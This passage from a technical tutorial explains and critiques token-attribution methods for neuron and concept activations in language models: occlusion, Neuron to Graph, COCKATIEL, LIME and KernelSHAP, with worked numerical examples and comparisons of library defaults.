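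Averaged over many captions, scores in the visual pathway were highest for nouns, followed by adjectives and then verbs, and were low for most function words. The textual pathway was sensitive to most types of words, and was more sensitive than the visual pathway to prepositions, determiners and particles. This fits what the pathways were trained to do. To illustrate the scores, Kádár and colleagues removed the highest-scoring word, "baby", from a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, and the network retrieved a picture of a man lying on a bed.

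They note that the same calculation works for any network that turns sentences of different lengths into fixed-size vectors. For a sentence classifier, they suggest comparing the activations just before the softmax.

### Single neurons and their context

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used occlusion to describe every neuron in the feed-forward parts of a small language model. The model has 18,432 such neurons, 3,072 in each of its six layers, and describing them all took about 48 hours on one graphics card.

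For each neuron, they started from the training texts that activated it most strongly. In each text they located the pivot, the token at which the neuron's activation was highest. To find the shortest context that still activates the neuron, they started at the pivot and added the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reached at least half of its original value. They only had to search to the left because this model predicts the next token, so later tokens cannot affect the activation at the pivot. In a BERT classifier, the search would have to extend in both directions.

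Occlusion comes next. Foote and colleagues replaced each remaining token in turn with a padding token and measured the activation at the pivot again. The importance of a token is the relative fall,

α = 1 − (activation with the token padded) / (original activation).

For the invented unit, this would give 2/3 for "terribly", 2/3 for "boring" and 1/3 for "film". Padding, unlike deletion, keeps the pivot at the same position.

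The formula printed in the paper inverts this fraction, dividing the original activation by the padded one. This must be a misprint. It would give "boring" a score of 1 − 3/1 = −2 and "film" a score of 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so the more important word would get the lower score. It would also divide by zero if padding a token reduced the neuron's activation to zero. In the paper's explanation, a large fall in activation means that a token is important, and the next step keeps the tokens whose score is above a threshold. Both make sense only if the padded activation is divided by the original.

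Foote and colleagues replaced the important tokens with likely alternatives from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find out what else activates the neuron. They kept the altered texts that still produced more than half of the original activation, then merged all the texts into a graph of token patterns. They tested how well the graph predicted when the neuron fires on new texts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A simple lookup table that ignored context reached 0.53 and 0.27.

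These results measure the whole procedure, so we can't tell from them how much the occlusion step contributes or whether its scores are correct. The decline in later layers is probably due more to the neurons than to occlusion. Neurons there tend to respond to abstract ideas that many different words can express, and ten example texts per neuron cover only some of those words.

### Concepts in COCKATIEL

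*COCKATIEL*, by Jourdan and colleagues, most closely matches the task of explaining activations inside a text classifier. It finds concepts in a classifier's hidden vectors, ranks them by their effect on the class, and uses occlusion to find the words that contribute to each concept.

The classifier is RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained more extensively. Its classification head has one hidden layer, and Jourdan and colleagues added a rectifier after that layer so that the activations can't be negative. They then took excerpts from texts that the model assigns to one class and applied non-negative matrix factorization to the excerpts' activations, which gives the approximation A ≈ UWᵀ described earlier. The excerpts were either entire reviews or sentences of at least six words. Jourdan and colleagues consider one or two words too short to express a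 concept.

To rank the concepts, they multiplied each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilt the hidden vector from the altered coefficients, and ran the rest of the classifier on it. Jourdan (2024) specifies in her doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, that they recorded the logit of the class under study. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this logit's variance that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others.

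The words come in only at the end. Jourdan and colleagues replace one word or clause with a zero, run the model up to the chosen layer, and fit the concept coefficients again while keeping W fixed. The score of element j for concept k is

φ(k, j) = u_k(x) − u_k(x without j),

which is the occlusion formula with a concept coefficient as the target.

The result depends on how one refits the coefficients. The factorization fits all concepts together, but the formula printed for the occlusion step fits concept k alone, by finding the u ≥ 0 that minimises ‖h(x) − u·w_k‖², where w_k is column k of W. Since neither vector has negative entries, the solution is simply

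u = ⟨h(x), w_k⟩ / ‖w_k‖².

Fitting the concept coefficients together can give different scores from fitting them separately. Suppose the two concepts are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), and removing a word changes the hidden vector from (3, 1) to (2, 2). Fitted together, the coefficients change from (2, 1) to (0, 2), so the word scores 2 for the first concept and −1 for the second. Fitted separately, they change from (3, 2) to (2, 2), so the scores are 1 and 0. Anyone explaining a concept coefficient should therefore state which fit they used.

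Jourdan and colleagues colour each word by the concept for which it is most important, with darker shades for higher scores. This requires comparing scores between concepts, whose scales are arbitrary unless one fixes the length of the columns of W. Changing a concept's scale could therefore change a word's colour.

### What the COCKATIEL experiments test

Jourdan and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews and film reviews. The beer reviews discuss appearance, aroma, palate and taste, and human annotators had marked the passages on each aspect in 994 of them. The classifier learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues selected the concept that best matched the marked passages. They compared the result with five methods that train a new model to select passages. The strongest of these was ConRAT, by Antognini and Faltings. The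 table gives averages over the four aspects, in per cent.

| Method | Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | l = 20 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| COCKATIEL | 20 concepts | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT | l = 10 | 38.2 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| COCKATIEL | 10 concepts | 39.5 | 58.4 | 45.5 |

The paper claims an advantage in precision, recall and F1, but COCKATIEL's average precision with 20 concepts is lower than ConRAT's. The advantage comes mostly from recall, because COCKATIEL finds more of the marked passages. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the paper uses the same annotations to choose the best concept for each aspect and to score it.

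Using IMDB film reviews, Jourdan and colleagues masked concepts one by one and measured the logit. It fell faster when they masked concepts in order of their Sobol indices than in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. When they added concepts back, the logit likewise rose fastest in Sobol order. They repeated this on ten sets of 10,000 reviews, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

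Neither experiment tests the occlusion step. The captions of the beer examples attribute the concepts to the matrix factorization, and the IMDB experiment masks concepts instead of words. Occlusion only colours the example sentences. The appendix contains more of these sentences, some coloured once by word and once by clause, but no measurement of whether the coloured words are responsible for the concepts.

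This gap matters because Jourdan and colleagues named the concepts by hand, choosing names such as "the worst movie" and "boring/stupid movie" after looking at the words that occlusion had highlighted. If occlusion missed some of the words behind a concept, the name could be misleading even if the concept and its rank were sound. They acknowledge that different people might interpret the same words differently. They justify using occlusion by citing an earlier comparison by Fel and colleagues, in which it was more faithful than several gradient methods and a method based on Sobol indices. That comparison was about the classifier's output, so it is only indirect evidence that occlusion is faithful for concept coefficients.

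### When either word is enough

Occlusion can miss every word that matters. Suppose a unit has the value 1 if the text contains "dull" or "boring", and 0 otherwise. On "a dull and boring film" the unit is active, and removing either word alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Both words therefore get a score of zero, as do all the others. If the unit were active only when both words were present, removing either one would turn it off, so each would get credit for the whole activation.

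| The unit fires if the text contains | Activation | Score of "dull" | Score of "boring" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "boring" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dull" and "boring" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An occlusion score of zero therefore means only that removing the token doesn't change the activation while all the other tokens are present. The token may still influence the activation when others are removed too.

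Units of this kind are plausible in a real classifier. The maximum over positions can behave this way, as with the earlier latent that fires on both "boring" and "dull". Self-attention can have a similar effect. The attention weights at each position add up to one, so a unit that collects information from negative words may receive about the same signal from one such word as from two. Foote and colleagues found a neuron in the fifth of the model's six layers that responds to imports of several common Python packages. They suggest that such a neuron could combine earlier neurons by firing when any one of them does, but they did not check this.

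A reviewer who disliked a film also usually says so several times, which makes any single word less necessary. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, found that deleting one word hardly changed ChatGPT's predictions on 100 sentences from film reviews. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because each prediction was a confidence level that ChatGPT wrote out as a number, and such numbers tend to be round, which could also hide small changes.

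Adding each word on its own to an empty text solves the problem for "dull" and "boring", since either word alone raises the activation from 0 to 1. But this fails when a unit responds only to a combination of words. In "terribly boring film", all three words score zero because no single word activates the invented unit. Running both the removal and addition versions takes about twice as many passes, but it at least shows when their scores differ.

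The shortening step in *Neuron to Graph* also helps with redundant words, though only partly. Suppose a neuron activates on the pivot "film" if either "dull" or "boring" comes before it, and the text contains both, with "boring" closer to "film". The search moves left from "film" and stops at "boring", where the neuron becomes active again. This leaves "dull" out of the shortened text, so occlusion gives "boring" the full score. The method identifies only one of the two words that can activate the neuron, and it picks that word solely because it is closer to the pivot.

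### Cost, repeatability and phrases

Despite this weakness, occlusion is practical because it needs only d + 1 forward passes for a text of d tokens, one for the full text and one for each removal. An 18-word sentence takes 19 passes if each word counts as one token. Huang and colleagues used an average of 183 altered texts per sentence to run LIME on sentences of about this length.

Occlusion has no sampling noise. With dropout (which switches off random units during training) turned off, the same model, text and replacement always produce the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. A difference between two words' scores therefore reflects a real difference in how the unit responded to their removal. The scores can still be wrong, as with the unit that fires on "dull" or "boring", where occlusion gives both words a score of zero every time.

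Removing several tokens together is the most direct remedy. For a group S, the score is

φ_S = v(full text) − v(full text without S).

Removing "dull" and "boring" together lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so the pair gets a score of 1. Comparing the pair with its members then shows how the two words work together:

r = φ_{ij} − φᵢ − φⱼ.

For the unit that fires on either word, r = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the unit that needs both, r = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For "terribly" and "boring" in the invented unit, r = 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. A positive r suggests that the words can replace each other, and a negative r that they depend on each other.

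Testing every pair takes another d(d − 1)/2 passes. That is 190 for a text of 20 tokens, which is practical, but 129,795 for a text of 510 tokens, the most that BERT accepts besides its two special tokens. Testing pairs also isn't enough if three words can replace one another, because removing any two leaves the third.

Removing whole phrases or clauses takes much less computation than removing single words, since a text has fewer clauses than words. Jourdan and colleagues offer this option and note that it makes explanations easier to read but less detailed. They also recommend choosing pieces of text that fit the concepts, so that one doesn't remove entire clauses to explain a concept learned from single words. Removing clauses solves the redundancy problem only when all the interchangeable words are in the same clause. In "The plot is dull. The acting is boring.", removing either sentence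 leaves the unit active, so both sentences get a score of zero. Detecting that either one is enough requires removing words from different parts of the text together, usually without knowing in advance which words to group.

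## LIME fits a weighted linear model to random removals

LIME removes random groups of words from the text and fits a linear model to the resulting activations. The model approximates the target activation near the original text, and LIME measures each word's importance by its slope in the model. Because the groups are random, LIME sometimes removes interchangeable words such as "dull" and "boring" together, without anyone having to know in advance which words to group.

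The simple model, called a surrogate, gives every token a fixed contribution:

v(z) ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d.

The score of token i is its slope bᵢ. LIME chooses the intercept b₀ and the slopes to minimise

Σₖ πₖ (v(zᵏ) − b₀ − Σᵢ bᵢzᵢᵏ)² + λ Σᵢ bᵢ²,

where zᵏ is the presence vector of the k-th altered text. The weight πₖ is larger for altered texts that are close to the original, and the penalty λ discourages large slopes.

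### The algorithm and its settings

*Why Should I Trust You?* presents LIME for any kind of input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the released code handles text. For a text of d words, the code draws a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely, then removes s of the words at random. By default it uses 5,000 texts, the first of which is the unaltered original.

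By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one and removes them together. According to the LIME package's documentation, users should turn this off only if the classifier uses word order, as BERT does. With the default off, each occurrence gets its own score, and LIME replaces each removed word with "UNKWORDZ" unless the user supplies another string.

The distance between an altered text and the original depends only on how many words are missing. LIME takes the cosine distance between the presence vector and a vector of ones, which is 1 − √(1 − s/d) when s words are gone. Removing "not" therefore moves a text exactly as far as removing "the". A kernel then turns the distance into a weight:

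π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)).

The kernel width ν determines how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because distances there are multiplied by 100. For a 20-word text, the weight is 0.99 with one word missing, 0.50 with ten missing and 0.14 with fifteen missing. The original paper prints the kernel without the factor of 2, so the same width gives a narrower kernel there.

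LIME also limits the explanation to a few words. In the original paper, it selects them with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the slopes and sets many of them to exactly zero. It then fits ordinary least squares to the selected words. The LIME package keeps ten words by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words to the model one at a time. Otherwise, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest slopes. It then fits a ridge regression to the selected words, using the squared penalty in the formula above. TensorWatch's `explain_instance_with_data()`, a copy of LIME's regression code, sets λ to 1.

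Words that LIME does not select get no score, and part of their influence can be attributed to the selected words. This is because the number of words removed varies between altered texts, so any two words tend to be present or absent together. In a 20-word text, the correlation between the presence of two words is about 0.14 under the default sampling and weights. Setting `feature_selection='none'` gives every word a score and avoids this misattribution.

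Other libraries use the name LIME for somewhat different procedures. The table compares the package's defaults with those in Captum's source code and on the reference page for Interpreto's *LIME*.

| Setting | LIME package | Captum | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts | 5,000 | 25 | 100 |
| Removal | random number of words | each feature with probability ½ | each word with probability ½ |
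| Cosine distance between | presence vectors | the model's inputs | presence vectors |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 1 | computed by a default function |
| Regression | ridge on ten selected words | lasso | weighted linear model |

If the inputs are token IDs, Captum's distance is larger when a word with a high ID is removed than when one with a low ID is removed, even though the IDs are arbitrary labels. Users can instead supply their own function to compute the weights from the presence vector.

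### Fitting the raw activation

The original paper defines the number to explain as the probability of a class, or a yes-or-no indicator of it. The LIME package therefore takes a function that returns a table of probabilities, with one row per text and one column per class. But the regression can fit any column of numbers, so the column can hold a unit's raw activation on each text instead of a class probability. The package numbers columns from 0 and explains column 1 by default, so a user who supplies a single column must also set `labels=(0,)`.

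When LIME explains a neuron's activation, the slopes are in the units of the activation. The neuron's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the ranking of tokens under ridge regression, but it can under the lasso, because the lasso's penalty stays the same when the activation grows or shrinks. With Captum's penalty of 0.01, independent half-removal and equal weights, the lasso moves every slope towards zero by about 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. A neuron whose largest slope is 0.03 would get a score of zero for every token, even if its activation varied in a perfectly regular way. Standardising the activation first, or using ridge regression instead, prevents this.

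### Kernel width and the three-word example

For "terribly boring film", suppose that all eight texts in the table of the invented unit have the same weight and that there is no penalty. The slope of a word is then the average activation of the four texts that contain it minus the average of the four that don't. For "boring" this is

(0 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 − (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.25.

"Terribly" also gets 1.25, "film" gets 0.75, and the intercept is −0.75. Each slope is the average effect of adding that word to each combination of the other two. Adding "boring" raises the activation by 0 if no other word is present, by 2 with "terribly", by 1 with "film" and by 2 with both, which averages to 1.25. Occlusion uses only the effect of adding "boring" when both other words are present.

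Suppose the kernel is narrowed until only the full text and the three texts with one word missing have noticeable weight. The surrogate has four unknowns, an intercept and three slopes, so it can fit the four activations 3, 1, 1 and 2 exactly. Its slopes are 2, 2 and 1, which are the occlusion scores.

| Texts that count | "terribly" | "boring" | "film" | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's random removals, no kernel | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
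| All eight texts equally | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| LIME's random removals, default kernel | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.81 | −1.30 |
| Full text and single removals | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME measures a word's effect in the nearly complete text, while with a wide kernel it measures the word's average effect when many other words are missing. The first row shows that the sampling acts as a second kernel. In a three-word text, LIME removes all the words in a third of its samples, and these empty texts lower the slopes.

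The ranking is the same in all four rows, but this is not guaranteed. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the slope of the word "came" in one review was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Such a reversal can occur when a word lowers the target in the nearly complete text but raises it once many other words are gone. The documentation of eli5, another library with a version of LIME, also contains a warning that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

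Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The meaning of a width also depends on the distance used. For example, removing ten of 20 words gives a cosine distance of 0.29 but a Hamming distance, which counts the removed words, of 10. With a width of 0.25, the resulting sample keeps half its weight under the cosine distance and practically none under the Hamming distance. In *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo therefore look for widths that allow a fair comparison between distances.

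Captum's default width of 1 makes the kernel almost flat. When zeros replace the removed inputs, the cosine distance can't exceed 1, so no altered text has a weight below exp(−½) ≈ 0.61. Apart from the effect of the lasso, the result is close to the row with equal weights.

Narrowing the kernel is an awkward way to compute occlusion scores in the LIME package. It lowers the weights of the altered texts while the penalty λ stays at 1, which eventually shrinks every slope towards zero. To prevent this, one would have to lower λ along with the kernel width.

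### Fitting a line to a mostly silent unit

If a sparse unit activates only when several words are present together, most random removals reduce its activation to zero, and LIME fits its linear model largely to those zeros. This problem is rare with class logits.

Suppose a unit is 1 if two particular words of a 20-word text are both present, and 0 otherwise. When LIME removes s words, both remain with probability (20 − s)(19 − s)/(20 × 19). Averaged over s = 1, …, 20, this probability is 0.3, so the unit is active in 30% of the samples. If each word is removed independently with probability ½, as in Captum and Interpreto, the unit is active in 25% of the samples.

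The table extends this to units that need more words. The share for LIME uses Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, which gives the probability that p given words all survive as (d − p)/((p + 1)d). The last two columns assume that each word is removed independently with probability 1/2 and that all samples have equal weight. R² is the share of the activation's variance that the surrogate reproduces, which here is p/(2ᵖ − 1).

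| Words needed | Active samples, LIME | Active samples, half-removal | Slope of each needed word | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 21% | 13% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 16% | 6% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 13% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With enough samples the ranking is still correct, because the needed words all get the same slope and the others get zero. But the size of the slopes is misleading. For a unit that needs five words, the slopes add up to only 0.31, although the activation is 1.

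LIME's kernel reduces the problem because it gives the most weight to texts with few missing words, where the unit tends to be active. For the unit that needs two words, the samples where it is active are only 30% of the total but have 51% of the weight under the default kernel. Captum's flat kernel barely reduces the problem. Captum's 25 samples also may not include the original text. If a unit needs four words, it is inactive in all 25 samples in about one run out of five, and every token then gets a score of zero.

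In a discussion that Lightrun reposted, a user of the LIME package reported that 300 to 400 of about 800 explanations contained only zeros. The user's code passed LIME the classifier's `predict` function, which in common libraries returns a class label instead of a probability. A label that stays the same under every removal would produce these zeros, just as a silent unit does.

### More active samples and a check on the fit

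The simplest remedy is to remove fewer words. In Interpreto, lowering the removal probability from 0.5 to 0.1 would keep both needed words in 81% of the samples instead of 25%. eli5's `max_replace` setting limits how many words its sampler can remove at once.

Removing fewer words at a time also changes what the slopes measure, as a narrower kernel does. Suppose each word stays with probability q, independently of the others. If a unit needs both "dull" and "boring", each word gets a slope of q. If either word is enough, each gets 1 − q.

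| Probability of keeping a word | Slope if both are needed | Slope if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 (limit, equal to occlusion) | 1 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, LIME finds the interchangeable words that occlusion misses, but the slopes alone don't show whether the unit needs both words or just one. The intercepts do, at −0.25 if both are needed and 0.25 if either is enough. At q = 0.9, more samples are active and the two kinds of unit are easy to tell apart, but the interchangeable words barely appear in the explanation. Huang and colleagues say that LIME captures non-linear interactions by removing several words at once. A linear surrogate captures them only as averages, so it helps to run LIME at two removal rates and compare the slopes.

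Another remedy is to fit the values before the rectifier. For the invented unit, a linear model fits these values exactly, so without a penalty the slopes are 2, 2 and 1 for any kernel width, and R² is 1. In a real network the fit is rarely exact, but these values still contain information about the words in samples where the output is zero.

The scores should be reported with a measure of how well the surrogate fits, whichever target is chosen. The original LIME paper notes that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even near the text, and suggests estimating the quality of the fit on the altered texts and showing it to the user. The LIME package returns R², computed with the same weights as the regression. In the three-word example with equal weights, R² is 0.83. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which is 2.5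 in this example, while the true value is 3. A large gap between these two values shows that the surrogate fits poorly at the original text, which R² can miss because that text is only one of many in the regression.

R² overstates how well the surrogate fits when there are few samples, because LIME calculates it on the same texts it used for the fit. With 20 words and 25 altered texts, an ordinary regression on pure noise has an average R² of 20/24 = 0.83, as high as in the worked example. With 5,000 texts, the average is 0.004. Anyone who uses a few dozen samples should therefore calculate R² on a fresh set of removals. If the unit is inactive in all of them, R² is undefined, and reporting the share of active samples shows why.

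### What theory establishes about the slopes

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed the default text version of LIME as it stood in October 2020. They prove that as the number of altered texts grows, the slopes settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. They also give a formula for these values. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the slope of word j is approximately proportional to

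E[v | word j kept] − (1/d) Σₖ≠ⱼ E[v | word k kept],

where E[v | word j kept] is the average target over the altered texts that contain word j. A word scores highly if the target tends to be higher in texts that keep it than in texts that keep some other word.

For a target that is 1 when p particular words are all present, they show that these words get large slopes and the others get slopes near zero. They approximate the gap between the slopes of a needed and an unneeded word as 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), again for a long text and a wide kernel. This is 0.5 for two words, 0.2 for four and 0.14 for five. If each word is instead removed independently with probability one half, the gap shrinks faster as p grows, to 0.06 for five words. LIME's method of drawing the number of removals therefore suits units that need several words better, because it produces more texts with only a few words missing.

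One of their test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If all three words are present, removing any one of them doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. In 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, these three words got clearly positive slopes and the rest got slopes near zero, as the theory predicts. "Food", which is enough on its own to make the model return 1, got the largest slope.

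The theorem's guarantee requires a number of altered texts that grows with d⁹ and with exp(10/ν²). At the default width, the second factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee does not cover a run with 5,000 texts. The close match in the experiments suggests that far fewer texts are enough for simple models, but those models were decision trees and linear functions of word frequencies, not neural networks.

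The analysis also assumes that LIME scores every word and that the penalty λ is zero. Mardaoui and Garreau justify the second assumption by noting that a penalty of 1 has little effect with 5,000 samples and a text of a few dozen words. With 100 samples, equal weights and each word removed independently with probability one half, the same penalty shrinks each slope by about 4%, and by more if a kernel reduces the weights.

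Their models take as input word frequencies scaled by how rare each word is (TF-IDF), which ignore word order. The convergence result and the general formula should still apply to an activation inside BERT, since they need only a bounded number for each combination of kept words. For linear models, they also show that a word's slope is about 1.36 times its contribution to the model's output. This result does not apply to BERT activations, because the factor 1.36 arises from the way TF-IDF rescales the remaining words after each deletion.

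## KernelSHAP shares out the activation by Shapley values

KernelSHAP is based on the idea that token scores should add up to the difference between the activation on the full text and the activation on the empty text. Each token's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. For "terribly boring film", the activation rises from 0 to 3. KernelSHAP's scores add up to 3, while the occlusion scores add up to 5 and LIME's slopes with equal weights add up to 3.25.

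These shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the tokens are the players, and v gives the winnings of each group of tokens. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a regression much like LIME's produces the same values.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

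We start with the empty text, restore the words one at a time, and credit each word with the rise in activation when we restore it. Each word returns to its original place in the sentence, whatever order we restore them in. Three words can be restored in six orders.

| Order of arrival | "terribly" | "boring" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| terribly, boring, film | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| terribly, film, boring | 0 | 2 | 1 |
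| boring, terribly, film | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| boring, film, terribly | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| film, terribly, boring | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| film, boring, terribly | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

Each row adds up to 3, so the averages do too.

The number of orders grows quickly, but many of them repeat the same comparison. When "boring" arrives, the rise depends only on which words are already there, not on how they got there. Grouping the orders by the set S of earlier tokens gives the usual formula,

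φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S and i) − v(S)),

where S runs over all sets of tokens that do not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S arrive before i. For "boring", it is 1/3 when no word has arrived, 1/6 when only "terribly" has, 1/6 when only "film" has, and 1/3 when both have. The corresponding rises are 0, 2, 1 and 2, and their weighted average is again 7/6.

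LIME with equal weights gives each of the same four rises a weight of 1/4, which produces an average of 1.25. In game theory, this average is called the Banzhaf value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the Banzhaf value weights every set of players equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every order of arrival equally.

Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* routine follows the table directly, drawing random orders (25 by default) and averaging the rises. A companion routine uses every order, but its documentation recommends it only for fewer than about seven features, because it runs the network for every step of every order. Six words take 6 × 6! = 4,320 evaluations, although they have only 64 presence vectors. Both routines also accept an activation as the target.

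### The rules behind the formula

Shapley derived the formula from a short list of rules that a fair division should follow. Applied to tokens and an activation, they are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(full text) − v(empty text). Papers on explainability also call this completeness or local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two tokens get the same score if adding either one to any set of other tokens has the same effect.
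- Dummy: a token gets zero if adding it never changes the activation.
- Additivity: the scores for a sum of two targets are the sums of the scores for each.

The names are confusing, because the requirement that one target's scores add up to a total is called "efficiency", while "additivity" in this list concerns the sum of two targets.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four rules. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which starts with a simple unit that equals 1 when all the words in some group are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy rule gives words outside the group a score of zero, and symmetry and efficiency together give each of the k words inside it a score of 1/k. Every response function that is zero on the empty text is a sum of multiples of such units, so additivity determines all its scores.

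For the invented unit, the multiples are the group contributions from the discussion of occlusion: 2 for "terribly" and "boring", 1 for each of them with "film", and −1 for all three words. "Terribly" therefore gets

2/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 7/6.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) credits this equal sharing of group contributions to a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1963. Occlusion instead gives each word in a group the group's whole contribution, so its scores add up to too much.

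Lundberg and Lee replace part of the list with a rule they call consistency. If a network changes so that adding a token raises the target at least as much as before, whatever other tokens are present, the token's score must not fall. This rule matters when comparing the same unit before and after further training. Occlusion also satisfies consistency but violates efficiency.

### Redundant words share the credit

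On "a dull and boring film", the unit that fires on "dull" or "boring" has the value 1, but occlusion gives both words zero. If the words are added one at a time, "dull" is added before "boring" in half of all possible orders and turns the unit on. In the other half, "boring" turns it on. These two words therefore each get a Shapley value of one half, and the other words get zero.

Shapley values help in the same way when the activation is a maximum over positions. The earlier latent reaches 5.0 on "boring" and 4.8 on "dull", and occlusion gives "boring" only 0.2. If neither word affects the latent's value at the other's position, the Shapley values are 2.6 for "boring" and 2.4 for "dull", because the 4.8 that either word could supply is split equally and "boring" gets the remaining 0.2.

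Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people a similar problem, in which three men answer 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly and together win a dollar for each correct answer of the best player. Shapley values divide the 5 dollars into 3, 2 and 0. In another task, 30 people divided a sickness score between fever and cough. The score is 5 with either symptom alone but 2 with both. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it comes first and the −3 it adds when it comes second. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, including LIME. This is evidence that people find the division reasonable, but it doesn't show that the scores describe what happens inside a network.

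### From orders to a weighted regression

KernelSHAP doesn't go through the orders. Like LIME, it fits an additive surrogate to the activations of partial texts, but it replaces LIME's kernel with a weight that depends on the number s of tokens kept:

w(s) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of d. There is no penalty on the slopes. Lundberg and Lee prove that when the regression includes all the presence vectors, its slopes are exactly the Shapley values. They found while writing the paper that econometricians had already described Shapley values as the solution of such a minimisation.

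For three tokens, a text with one word has the weight 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3, and a text with two words has 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3. All six partial texts therefore count equally. For the empty and the full text, the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite. A regression with an infinite weight on a text must reproduce its activation exactly, since any error there would make the weighted sum infinite. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, therefore write the two texts as constraints:

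b₀ = v(empty text),

b₁ + … + b_d = v(full text) − v(empty text).

Software can either use the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns or replace infinity with a large number. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, gives 10⁶ as an example. With a large number in place of infinity, the scores add up only approximately.

The regression for the invented unit is small enough to solve by hand. The constraints are b₀ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 3. The three one-word texts all have the activation 0, so their squared errors are b₁², b₂² and b₃². The surrogate predicts b₁ + b₂ = 3 − b₃ for "terribly boring", whose activation is 2, so the squared error there is (1 − b₃)². In the same way, "terribly film" gives (2 − b₂)² and "boring film" gives (2 − b₁)². The regression minimises

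b₁² + (2 − b₁)² + b₂² + (2 − b₂)² + b₃² + (1 − b₃)².

Taken separately, the terms are smallest at b₁ = 1, b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 1/2, which add up to 2.5, but the constraint requires 3. Moving any of the three slopes away from these values by the same amount increases its term equally, so each slope rises by a third of the missing 0.5, which gives 7/6, 7/6 and 2/3.

With more tokens, the weights are no longer equal. In a 20-word text, each version with one word kept or one word missing has a weight of 1/20, while each version with ten words kept has a weight of about one millionth. Although there are far more ten-word versions, the 40 versions with one word kept or missing carry 30% of the total weight. LIME's default kernel also gives a high weight, 0.99, to versions with one word missing, but only 0.008 to those with one word kept. KernelSHAP gives both kinds the same weight because a word is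 as likely to be added first as last.

As in LIME, a sparse unit is inactive on many of the partial texts, but the constraints keep this from shrinking the sum of the attributions. For a unit that is 1 when five particular words are all present, LIME with independent half-removal gives slopes that add up to 0.31. The Shapley values are 1/5 for each word, so they add up to 1.

For texts of ordinary length, KernelSHAP has to use a sample of the partial texts. The constraints still hold exactly, however poor the sample is, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Suppose the sample for "terribly boring film" contains only the three one-word texts, all with an activation of 0. The best slopes are then 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 3 as they should, but "film" gets the same score as "boring".

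### The activation of the empty text

Efficiency means that the Shapley values sum to v(full text) − v(empty text), so the activation on the full text does not by itself determine how much the words share. The invented unit's activation and pre-activation are both 3 on the full text, but the pre-activation is −2 on the empty text, so the words share 5 for the pre-activation and 3 for the activation. Because the pre-activation is additive, its Shapley values are exactly the weights 2, 2 and 1.

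A third unit might compute 2 + z₂. Its value on "terribly boring film" is also 3, but it is still 2 when all the words are removed. "Boring" therefore gets 1, and the other words get 0.

| Target | Full text | Empty text | Amount to share | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
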